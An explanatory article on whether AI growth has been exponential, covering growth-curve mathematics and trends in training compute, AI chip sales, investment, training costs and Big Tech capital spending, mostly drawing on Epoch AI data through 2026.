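# Has AI growth been exponential, and how can an exponential trend be told from a hype cycle?

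## What does it mean to say that AI growth is exponential?

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means large models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, images and other data and can then write, answer questions, produce software or carry out longer tasks on a computer. Developers make these models by training them, which can take months on thousands of specialised chips. Since about 2010, the computing power used for training has risen enormously. Companies have increased their spending on chips and data centres, models have improved on tests, and revenue from selling access to them has grown quickly. People in the industry often call all of this exponential. Sceptics reply that exponential growth does not last, and some see a hype cycle or a bubble.

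The exact meaning of "exponential" is narrower than the everyday one. A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in each equal period. Savings that earn a fixed 2% a year grow exponentially, although they take 35 years to double. If a company's sales triple in one year, grow by half in the next and by a tenth in the third, they have grown almost fivefold, but not exponentially, because the factor kept falling. The speed of AI's growth therefore doesn't determine whether that growth is exponential.

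### Growth factor and doubling time

Exponential growth follows the formula x(t) = x0·e^(rt), where x0 is the starting quantity, t is the time in years, e is the constant 2.718…, and r is the growth rate. Each year the quantity multiplies by e^r, its yearly growth factor. A rate of 0.69 gives a factor of 2, and a rate of 1.61 gives a factor of 5. The formula follows from assuming that the quantity always grows in proportion to its present size (dx/dt = r·x). Bacteria in fresh broth fit it well for a while, because twice as many bacteria produce twice as many offspring.

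The doubling time comes from setting x(t) equal to 2·x0. The starting value cancels, which leaves 2 = e^(rt), so t = ln 2 / r, where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is therefore the same for every starting value (Purdue University calculus notes). This gives a simple check on any claim of exponential growth. A quantity that went from 1 to 2 in six months should also go from 1,000 to 2,000 in six months. If the later doubling takes a year, the growth rate has fallen, even though the absolute increase is much larger.

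Some writers on AI give a yearly factor and others a doubling time, so it helps to be able to convert. If g is the yearly factor,

doubling time in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln g

The doubling time in months is about 8.32 (12 times the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, the computing power behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the doubling time is 8.32 / 1.61, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI's figure for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, which gives a doubling time of 9 months. Epoch AI also expresses these rates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold rise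 takes about 17 months.

Conversely, a doubling time of d months gives an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/d). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. That is 2^3.33, or about tenfold growth a year. For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026), the evaluation group where Kinniment and colleagues work, had found a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Moving from the older doubling time to the newer one roughly doubles r, but the gap in total growth widens each year. The older rate gives a factor of 3.6 after one year and 13 after two, while the newer rate gives 100 after two. Small errors in a doubling time compound in the same way, so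 long extrapolations from a short record should have wide margins of error.

A logarithmic plot shows whether growth is exponential. On an ordinary chart, equal heights stand for equal amounts, and any exponential looks flat for a long time before it shoots up. The point where it seems to take off has no significance, because it moves when the chart is extended by a few years. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula for exponential growth, x = x0·e^(r·t), gives ln x = ln x0 + r·t, which is a straight line with slope r. The line bends down if the growth rate falls and up if it rises.

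The logarithmic scale can also hide sizeable departures from a trend. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, a point that is off the trend line by a factor of 2 misses it by only 3% of the chart's height.

### Four ways to grow

Three patterns related to exponential growth also matter for AI. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and then slows towards a ceiling.

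The logistic curve comes from one change to the exponential's assumption: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K). In the College of Charleston's course notes, which treat it as a model of population, K is the size that the available resources can just sustain. While x is tiny compared with K the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is all but exponential. As x approaches K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is

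x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x0)/x0)·e^(−rt))

and its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, lies at half of K. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve), uses an epidemic as its example. Each patient infects others and cases multiply, until most people have had the disease and the infection runs out of new hosts.

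In the table, every quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year. Each year, the linear one adds 1 and the exponential one doubles. The super-exponential one grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, 2.1 in the second, 2.2 in the third and so on. The logistic one has the same r as the exponential and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
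| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 128 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 895 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 7,268 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 67,597 | 804 |

The linear column can be ruled out early, but the exponential and the logistic are much harder to tell apart. The logistic is 1.5% below the exponential after four years and 6% below after six, when the ceiling is still more than sixteen times higher than the curve. Estimates of AI growth have errors larger than that 6% gap. By year ten the logistic has just passed its inflection point and is half the exponential's value, and from then on the two are easy to tell apart.

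Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 years. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into a decade. No physical quantity can do this, so a hyperbolic trend in real data must eventually break down.

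Exponential growth also has to break down, though less dramatically. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) argues that AI's growth in power and use will level off, as every real exponential does, but leaves open how many doublings will come first. It says the limit could be electricity and water for data centres, or a loss of investors' money and patience. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that growth will level off, but objects that this need not happen at the moment when someone happens to be analysing it. Both points are right. Physics implies that a ceiling exists, but its height is an empirical matter, and the early part of the curve carries very little information about it.

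### Jumps and changes of slope

Real trends rarely follow a single straight line on a logarithmic plot. They can break in two ways that look similar at first but have very different consequences. A level shift is a one-time jump after which growth continues at the old rate, so the line moves up and runs parallel to its old course. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate, so the line becomes steeper or flatter.

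If a quantity doubles every year, a level shift that suddenly makes it four times as large puts it two years ahead of the old trend, and it stays two years ahead. A slope change from doubling to quadrupling every year makes it twice as large as the old trend after one year and four times as large after two. An observer who has only the latest value therefore can't tell the two changes apart two years after the break. After five years, the quantity is 32 times as large as the old trend if the slope changed, but still only four times as large if the level shifted.

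Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new AI chips added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth has slowed markedly, but it is still exponential at the lower rate and is not levelling off.

Even with good records, it can be hard to tell which curve best describes growth. In an earlier analysis, with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI fitted four curves to the training computation of AI models that ranked among the ten largest by that measure when released: a plain exponential, an exponential with a kink, an exponential broken by a jump, and a hyperbolic curve. The plain exponential gave 5.3-fold growth a year from 2010. The kinked and broken versions fitted better than the plain exponential in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, and the hyperbolic curve in none, so the trend did change, probably around 2018.

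It is less clear what changed. The data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs for the board game Go that used an exceptional amount of computation for their time. The jump scores slightly better than the kink if they are included and slightly worse if they are not. Excluding them also raises the estimated growth rate after the kink from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI says it is not confident in its interpretation, which seems right given how much the results depend on two data points.

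### Growth of what?

"AI growth" runs together at least four things, and much of the argument over whether it is exponential comes from people talking about different ones:

- inputs, chiefly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model
- money spent, on training runs, chips and data centres
- measured capability, meaning scores on tests or the length of task a model can complete
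- commercial value, for which revenue is the usual yardstick

AI companies spend money on compute, use it with better methods to build more capable models, and charge customers for that capability. But spending, compute, capability and revenue don't have to grow in proportion to one another, so one can grow exponentially while the next does not.

The link between money and compute is the most regular. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures, though the match is partly luck because the figures cover different periods. Even here, growth was uneven. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

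Exponential growth in compute can produce a different pattern of growth in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models' score has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason in written steps came out. Compute grew exponentially over that period. If a score rises by a fixed number of points each time compute doubles, exponential growth in compute produces a straight line. Time horizons, which are measured in hours, have grown exponentially over the same period. The two measures may well describe the same progress on different scales, much as an earthquake's magnitude rises by steps while the energy it releases multiplies. Doubling is meaningful only for time horizons, because hours have a true zero and the index's zero is arbitrary. A claim that capability is growing exponentially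 therefore needs to specify the measure.

The last link, from capability to commercial value, is the loosest. Revenue is the amount sold times its price, so if use of a model grew fivefold in a year while the price per use fell to a quarter, revenue would rise by only 25%. Test results may also be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds the extrapolated horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

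Although the gap is strikingly large, if it is constant, useful work could still be growing at the same rate as the test results, from a lower base. Naam also observes that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. This is more damaging because it would mean the growth rates differ, though four months is a short time to establish a growth rate.

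### Hype cycles and bubbles

A hype cycle is a rise in expectations beyond what a technology delivers, followed by disappointment and sometimes by recovery. A bubble is a rise in prices or investment that later earnings do not justify. Each definition compares two quantities, and a chart of fast growth shows only one of them.

Investment that doubles every year for four years follows the same curve whether or not the expected earnings eventually arrive. Exponential growth in the technology doesn't rule out a hype cycle or a bubble either. A technology that improves fivefold a year is growing exponentially, but it will still disappoint backers who promised tenfold, and investors can overpay for a company whose product improves exactly as forecast. An S-curve flattens near its ceiling and stays there, whereas in a bubble the price or the investment usually falls back once the earnings fail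 to appear.

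## Has the computing power used for AI grown exponentially?

Training compute has the longest record of any measure of AI's growth. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 across 428 notable models, doubling every 5.6 months. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. So the growth has been exponential, at least until mid-2025, though the rate has varied.

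The table shows some landmark models from Epoch AI's list. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Every model in the table except AlexNet, an image classifier, used more compute than any earlier model on Epoch's list.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly growth factor since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | |
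| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2.9 |
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 11 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.9 |

Compute rose about nine-billion-fold from the first row to the last, an average of 4.7-fold a year. It grew much faster than that in the four years between AlexNet and GNMT, Google's translation system, and much more slowly in the nearly four years after GNMT.

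### How the estimates are made

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so Epoch AI has to calculate it. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, its staff count operations where they can. To turn an input into an output, a neural network needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. Training compute is therefore roughly

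6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

If a paper lacks the details for this, the staff multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real training achieves, typically 30% to 50%. ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30% of that speed the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

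For well-documented models, estimating training compute from chip time and by counting operations gives similar results. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) put AlexNet at 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from chip time and 4.7 × 10^17 by counting operations.

Training compute is much harder to estimate for recent commercial models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI's estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI labels such estimates "speculative", meaning they could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, compared with a factor of 3 for its "confident" ones. For some models, it infers compute from test scores, by comparison with models whose scores and compute are both known. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects test scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

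Errors this large distort the growth rate less than one might expect. If every estimate were three times too high, the calculated growth rate would be the same. Random errors also largely cancel out across hundreds of models. But a few inaccurate points at the end of a short record can distort the growth rate badly. If someone calculates it from only the first and last points of a five-year series, a tenfold error in the last point turns fivefold annual growth into 3.2-fold if the estimate is too low, or 7.9-fold if it is too high.

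The choice of models matters at least as much. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if, for example, it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users or a state-of-the-art result, or if it cost enough to train. Some very small models qualify, so the list for 2023 includes both GPT-4 and Swift, a robotics model that used about 400 million times less compute. With so much scatter, the release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The growth rate is still fairly well determined. Epoch AI's regression table gives 4.7-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Its headline figure is slightly lower, at 4.4.

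Other selections of models give quite different rates. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since June 2017, more than twice as fast as for notable models in general. Language models started out small, and the largest of them caught up with the largest AI models of any kind around mid-2020. From then until May 2024, compute for the leading language models grew about fivefold a year. The 9.5-fold rate includes the one-off catch-up, so it overstates AI's underlying growth rate.

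### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which made the exponential growth of AI compute famous, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. It increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017. OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be sure that it would end soon. That summer, Carey (2018) questioned how long such growth could continue in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

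The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months ended almost at once. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of May 2020 would have used about 270 times as much compute as GPT-3 did. By July 2025, the extrapolation is roughly 50,000 times too high.

A larger dataset gave a slower rate. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues compiled it for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), and it later grew into the database behind Epoch AI's *AI Models*. According to Epoch AI's summary, compute for 98 models released between 2010 and 2022 grew 4.4-fold a year, a doubling time of just under six months. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for those five years, but it was a mistake to treat them as typical.

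Those years were unusual because researchers had started with so little computing power. AlexNet's creators trained it on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. By late 2016, according to OpenAI, a Google project that searched for better network designs ran 800 chips for 28 days. A large company that already owns the chips can easily go from using two to using 800, but repeating that 400-fold increase is much harder. Epoch AI offers a similar explanation, though without much confidence: early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, and runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

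The last data point was also less certain than it looked. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's list now puts it at 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less and well below GNMT a year earlier. The two estimates probably differ in what they count as training. Most of the AlphaGo programs' compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and leaving that out would greatly reduce the total. On the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero used only 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet.

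Yet the slowdown after 2016 doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero. The table above excludes that model, and growth still falls from 11-fold a year before GNMT to 2.9-fold a year afterward.

The slower rate, four- to fivefold growth a year, has predicted later models much better. In 2024, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at both fourfold and fivefold growth and got 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, had used about 2 × 10^25. The match was partly hindsight, because GPT-4 was in the data used to estimate those rates. Estimates based only on models released before GPT-3 would have ranged from 3.2-fold a year for notable models to 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out a year after the analysis. The same two rates give 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for its release date. Its estimated compute is 5.0 × 10^26, which is between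 the two and closer to the fourfold figure.

A later addendum to OpenAI's analysis extended it back to 1959. Until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that pace. The pre-2012 estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but AI's booms and "winters" of lost funding hardly show up in them. Compute kept growing through several hype cycles, so its steady growth is weak evidence against one.

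### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute can rise because developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI has estimated each trend since 2018 for the models with the most compute:

- the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.69-fold a year (80% interval: 1.5 to 1.91)
- the length of a run has grown 1.53-fold a year (1.37 to 1.71)
- the speed of the chips has grown 1.41-fold a year (1.36 to 1.48)

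Multiplying these three trends gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold Epoch AI measures directly, because each trend covers a somewhat different set of models. Among models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also be getting more out of each chip, since utilisation seems to have risen about 10% a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

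Only the speed of the chips depends directly on progress in hardware. The other two trends come from developers' willingness to pay for larger clusters and run them for longer. Growth in run length is the least sustainable of the three. In a separate analysis of large language models, Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

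How much a faster chip lowers the cost of training depends on its price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled only every five years, which implies that speed per dollar improved about 1.4-fold a year. The size and bandwidth of the chips' memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so computations limited by memory sped up less.

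Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold a year since 2023 (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66) covers all AI chips sold, weighted by spending and adjusted for inflation. The yearly improvement jumped from 6% before mid-2024 to nearly 100% afterwards, as buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 and related chips to the newer Blackwell chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to almost four fifths a year later, according to Epoch AI's sales figures.

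A longer comparison supports the average rate of 1.49-fold a year. Epoch AI again provides the estimate: Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which also works out to 1.49-fold a year over nine years. Without this comparison, the rate would normally deserve little trust, because it comes from three years of data with a single change of generation and depends on the start date. If the record starts in mid-2024, performance per dollar seems to double every year. Both the three-year and nine-year calculations use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

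### All the AI chips in the world

Companies use AI chips not only to train the largest models but also for experiments, smaller models and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore estimates the computing power of all AI chips from the main designers. It combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100.

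Growth in this measure slowed from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the slope change described earlier. It is still exponential, but the doubling time has gone from less than five months to nine. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, from which the company had booked no sales by July 2026. Sales can also rise sharply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that shipments of Google's own chips by its manufacturing partner, Broadcom, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

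A single trend line through the whole period hides the change in growth rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate from that January that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the surge of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for chips. It describes the past four years reasonably well but would be too high as a forecast for 2027 if the present rate holds.

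The sales figures are also uncertain, mostly by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a larger correction in March 2026, when the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new disclosures by the company. The estimates for Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI computing power, are more reliable because the company reports its revenue from AI chips.

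Chip sales measure new capacity, and the total in use can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The stock's growth rate lags behind changes in sales growth. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, because the chips already in it will become a negligible share of the total.

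The largest training runs have grown about twice as fast per year as the supply of new chips. This was possible because the runs lasted longer and the leading developers took a growing share of the world's chips, a share that cannot exceed 100%.

### Is the fivefold trend still visible?

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020. But there is very little public evidence for the past year and a half. Well into 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's figure. No developer has published a number close to that. In May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged that it had "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

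The missing models can bias the trend because they are not a random selection. Epoch AI's list of notable models has seven entries after Grok 4, the last from September 2025. The largest of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute. The list has no flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic after February 2025. Compute is easier to estimate for smaller models, which often have downloadable weights, because their developers publish more about them. A line fitted to the latest entries alone would therefore bend sharply down even if the largest runs had kept to the trend. Estimates from test scores could fill the gap, but the compute series would then partly measure capability, so comparing compute with capability would tell us much less.

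Data centres are hard to hide, so they provide an indirect check. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs filled the largest sites and kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow about 4.6-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing power has grown at a similar pace. Based on the company's disclosed electrical capacity, Epoch AI estimates that it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. However, OpenAI divides that capacity among training, research and customers, and the share used for its largest training run is unknown.

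By late 2026, it was physically possible to do a training run large enough to stay on the fivefold trend, about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, each of which performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, the site would need about 110 days to complete the run, which is not unusually long for a large run. It is not publicly known whether any company has devoted that much hardware to one model for that long.

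## Has investment in AI grown exponentially?

Investment in AI can mean the money that goes into AI companies, the cost of training a leading model, or the capital expenditure of the technology giants that build data centres, and these have grown at very different rates. Money going into AI companies has risen about 35% a year since 2013, despite a two-year slump. The cost of the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year since 2020. Capital expenditure at the four biggest spenders grew about 30% a year until 2022, stalled in 2023 and has since grown about 70% a year.

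Adding these amounts together would count some dollars more than once. Investors give money to OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends that income on more data centres.

### Money going into AI companies

The longest record of AI investment is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The record combines worldwide private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and public share offerings.

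| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($bn) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15 | |
| 2014 | 19 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25 | +34% |
| 2016 | 34 | +33% |
| 2017 | 54 | +59% |
| 2018 | 80 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103 | +30% |
| 2020 | 222 | +115% |
| 2021 | 361 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253 | +26% |
| 2025 | 582 | +130% |

Investment in AI grew roughly exponentially until 2019, at 30% to 59% a year. After that, growth was erratic. Investment more than tripled in two years, fell 44% in the next two, and then more than doubled in 2025.

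A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these totals gives growth of 35% a year and accounts for 92% of their variation. This close fit isn't strong evidence of exponential growth, because any series that rises fortyfold in twelve years will tend to fit such a line well, whether or not it rose steadily. The total was twice the fitted value in 2021, 41% below it in 2024, and almost equal to it in 2025.

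The swings in investment would have misled forecasters in both directions. Investment grew 49% a year from 2013 to 2021. Had it continued at that rate, it would have reached about $1.8 trillion in 2025, three times the actual figure. In 2023, someone looking at the same chart could reasonably have concluded that a bubble had burst.

Yet AI kept improving during the investment slump. ChatGPT came out in the middle of it, in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed four months later. Higher interest rates, which hurt start-ups of all kinds in 2022, are a likelier cause of the slump than a technical stall. A fall in investment is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limits.

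A few large deals can also change the total substantially. In 2020, private investment rose 27% and acquisitions 9%, but nearly all of the increase in total investment came from minority stakes and share offerings, which rose from about $9 billion to $108 billion. In 2025, OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone made up 12% of the world's private investment in AI. Acquisitions are a particularly poor measure of growth because they change who owns a company without necessarily funding new chips or research.

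Private investment alone has been somewhat steadier. It fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, while acquisitions fell 53%. By 2025 it had reached $345 billion, 13 times its 2017 level, which is growth of 38% a year. The figures exclude government money, an omission that matters most for China, where state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

### The cost of a training run

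Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train, and the figure depends on how the cost is calculated. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

Their main method charges each training run for the value its hardware loses during the run. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year, because newer ones offer more performance for the money, so a three-month run is charged roughly 8% of the hardware's starting value. They then add the cost of networking equipment and electricity. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the hardware for it would have cost about $800 million. The $40 million figure is a better guide to what a model costs a company that will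 reuse its chips, while the $800 million figure is a better guide to how much money a newcomer would need.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they priced the same kind of runs at cloud rental rates. This roughly doubled the costs but barely changed the growth rate, which was 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI now gives a faster rate, 3.5-fold a year. This may reflect a real acceleration, but the choice of models also matters. Without models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, the rate in Cottier and colleagues' data rises to about threefold. A few landmark models from Epoch AI's list of training costs, in 2023 dollars, suggest something similar:

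| Model | Released | Estimated cost | Yearly growth factor since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | $200,000 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | 3.0 |

The growth rate of cost depends on the starting model. Since GPT-3, growth looks steady, at about threefold a year. But OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, was more expensive than GPT-3. It had cost about $4 million five months earlier. From OpenAI Five to Grok 4, cost grew only 2.4-fold a year. As with training compute, part of the fast growth since 2020 comes from language models overtaking game-playing programs.

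Grok 4 came out after the period that Cottier and colleagues studied, so its estimated cost is a test of the two growth rates. Starting from GPT-4's cost, growth of 2.4-fold a year would give about $300 million in July 2025, and 3.5-fold would give about $730 million. The estimate for Grok 4 is between these two figures.

There is no good public evidence on what has happened since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, when the record was still roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. At 3.5-fold annual growth, it would have reached 65 times, or $2.6 billion. But the data, like the compute figures, omit the leading companies' recent models, so the record has probably stayed flat since Grok 4 more because companies keep their costs secret than because spending has stopped growing.

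The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they examined most closely, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost and electricity for 2% to 6%.

### Capital expenditure

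Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spend by far the largest sums, on data centres and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's (2026) tally of their results in *Follow the CAPEX*. That quarter's spending also equals 84% of their total for 2024. In the table, Microsoft's quarterly spending comes from Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and its growth rate is implied by Fitzgerald's total.

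| Company | Q3 2026 ($bn) | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026 in January ($bn) | Guidance for 2026 in October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

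The four companies' guidance, meaning what they tell investors to expect, totaled at least $640 billion in January and between $720 billion and $745 billion by July. The top of that range fell slightly in October, mainly because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after delays in getting capacity from other firms.

Microsoft's slower growth partly reflects a July change in how it accounts for long-term data-centre leases. The change lowered its reported capital expenditure but not its planned spending, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft counts new finance leases (long leases that work much like a purchase on credit), Meta counts the repayments on them, and Alphabet counts only cash spending.

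These differences can make growth in spending appear to slow when it hasn't. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance seems to leave only $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as for the third. But Amazon's $220 billion is cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for the company includes finance leases. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. That would be at least a fifth more than it spent in the third.

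### Was the growth steady?

The growth rate of capital expenditure has changed a lot over the past decade. A decade ago, the same four companies spent $31 billion a year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By 2022 their total was about $150 billion, based on the figures in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, excluding Oracle. That is growth of about 30% a year.

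Spending then stalled. Epoch AI fitted an exponential to the quarterly filings of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024. Dividing by 1.72 gives roughly $145 billion for 2023, slightly less than in 2022. Epoch AI's fit therefore starts from a low point, and starting it a year or two earlier would give a slower rate.

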